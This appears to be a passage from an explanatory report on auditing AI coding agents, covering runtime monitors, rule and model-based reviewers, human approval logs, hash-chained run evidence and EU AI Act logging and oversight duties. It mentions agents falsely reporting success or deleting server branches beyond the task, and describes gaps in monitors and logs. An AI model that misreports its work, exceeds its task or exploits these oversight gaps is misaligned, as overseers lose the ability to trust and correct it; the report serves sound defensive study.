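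Schneider's example of an enforceable rule forbids sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "not read" and "read". It switches to "read" at the first file read and from then on blocks any attempt to send. A check that judges each call separately can't enforce this rule. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* introduces policies that take earlier calls in the session into account. These policies are written in Dogwood, a language that builds on Cedar.

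The rule "The agent must eventually report every branch it deletes" falls outside Schneider's class. The agent could always still report in its next step, so the monitor can never establish that the rule has been broken. A deadline of ten further calls makes the rule enforceable, because the monitor can stop the agent before the eleventh. A deadline of ten minutes doesn't, because the time still runs out after the agent is stopped. A harness that can add its own actions could instead write the report itself.

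Schneider also points out that the monitor's definitions must be complete. A rule about sending messages works only if the monitor recognizes every way of sending one, and an auditor cannot establish that by analyzing the policy text.

### Why a particular call was allowed

An auditor can rerun a fixed-rule check with the saved rules and call and will get the same verdict. This is useful even when another method is just as accurate. Ravindran and Deochake implemented ToolGuardian's policy as logic rules, as hand-written risk scores, and as instructions to a language model. All three did equally well in the runtime tests, but only the logic version derives each verdict from listed facts through explicit rules that a reader can trace.

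A generated rule is harder to trace because the auditor can identify the rule that matched, but not necessarily why the model wrote it. The record must therefore also include the user's request. OpenAI makes a similar point about ordinary security logs, which record that a process started or a file changed but leave the user's intention unclear. Codex can export users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results and network verdicts to a company's own logging system.

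An auditor can tell from an approval record who answered, when, and for which call, but not whether the person read the question. When Anthropic's testers approved planted commands, a log would have shown each click as a decision. The command the testers saw also differed from the real one, so the harness should save the text the person saw as well as the call that ran.

Response time is useful mainly as evidence of carelessness. Nobody reads 60 branch names in half a second, but a two-minute delay doesn't show that the person was reading. A company could insert test prompts for harmless commands that look dangerous and count how many its developers refuse. This would give a refusal rate for the group but wouldn't prove anything about a single approval. The overall approval rate is even weaker evidence.

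An auditor may not be able to reproduce a reviewing model's verdict. In Yang and colleagues' repeated test, Claude Code's reviewer didn't always give the same verdict on the same action. To repeat a review properly, the auditor needs the exact model, its instructions and settings, and the text it received, which may omit things the acting model saw. If the vendor has since withdrawn the model or changed the instructions, the auditor can only learn what the current reviewer would decide, and a block today doesn't prove that the earlier reviewer would usually have blocked the same call.

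Saved explanations are of limited use to an auditor. In the auto mode design of March 2026, a call that passed the reviewer's first stage has a verdict but no explanation. Where an explanation exists, the model wrote it, and it may not describe what produced the verdict.

The table assumes that the harness keeps good records.

| | What was forbidden | Who could change it | Did the check run on every call | Why this call was allowed |
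|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The merged rules at that time | Anyone who could edit the files | Comparison with server logs can reveal gaps | The matching rule, which anyone can apply again |
| Flags | The value the harness used | Anyone with write access to the flag service | As for configuration, if the harness logs each lookup | The flag's value and targeting rule |
| Generated rules | The first rule set and all additions | Whoever could approve additions | As for configuration | The matching rule, but not always why the model wrote it |
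| Human approval | Only which calls needed an answer | The approver, including through standing approvals | Calls under a standing approval skip the question | Who answered and what they saw, but not whether they read it |
| Model judgment | The reviewer's instructions, but not their effect on each call | Administrators and the vendor | Exempt calls skip the review | A verdict and sometimes a reason; a repeat may differ |

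### Evidence from the whole run

An auditor who has only individual verdicts may still not know what the agent achieved or damaged. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, a proposal from August 2026, argue that the right unit of safety is a run with checkable evidence, rather than the model. They represent a run as a sequence of events, each with a type, a time, its content and a hash. The hash of event eᵢ also depends on the one before it:

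hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If somebody alters an old event, its hash and all later ones no longer match. This protects the log only if a copy of the latest hash is stored where that person can't change it, because someone who controls the entire log can recompute the chain. An auditor also can't use the chain to detect an event that the harness never recorded.

The proposal separates hard evidence, which a program can check without trusting the model, from soft evidence, which depends on what the model wrote. An agent's report that it left the server alone is soft evidence, as is a reviewing model's explanation of its verdict. A comparison of the server's list of branches before and after the run is hard evidence. Under the proposed contract, the harness accepts a task as finished only when the run contains the hard evidence specified in advance for that task.

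Ng and colleagues examined the public documentation of 12 agent systems. Eleven recorded tool outputs and nine recorded file changes, but only two had a documented gate of this kind. Those two were GitHub's Copilot coding agent, whose gate depends largely on the developers' own automated tests, and OSWorld, which is a benchmark rather than a product. Most of the systems therefore collected useful evidence but left the user to check it.

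The researchers acknowledge that such a gate, which runs after the agent has acted, can reject a false report of success but can't undo a deletion. Preventing one requires a permission check or a sandbox beforehand. The gate also depends on a good specification. If the required evidence for the branch task covers only the local branches, a run that also deleted some on the server would pass. For open-ended work without a checkable standard, the researchers recommend sending actions that can't safely be repeated to a person for approval, which brings back the problem of prompts going unread.

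### The EU's requirements for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act requires logging and human oversight for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The classification depends mainly on a system's purpose, so an agent that screens job applicants would generally count as high-risk, while one that tidies up code branches normally would not.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system reaches the market, and let the organization using the system monitor its operation. Both the provider and that organization must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The article doesn't require hash chains or verdicts that an auditor can reproduce.

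Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate to the system, those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Even a complete log of approvals would be poor evidence of effective oversight if tired users clicked the approval button by reflex.

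These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. According to the law firm Cobalt, that regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Even once the duties apply, the six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for an investigation. If nobody notices a harmful decision for eight months, the organization may already have lawfully deleted the log, unless another law requires it to keep the records longer.
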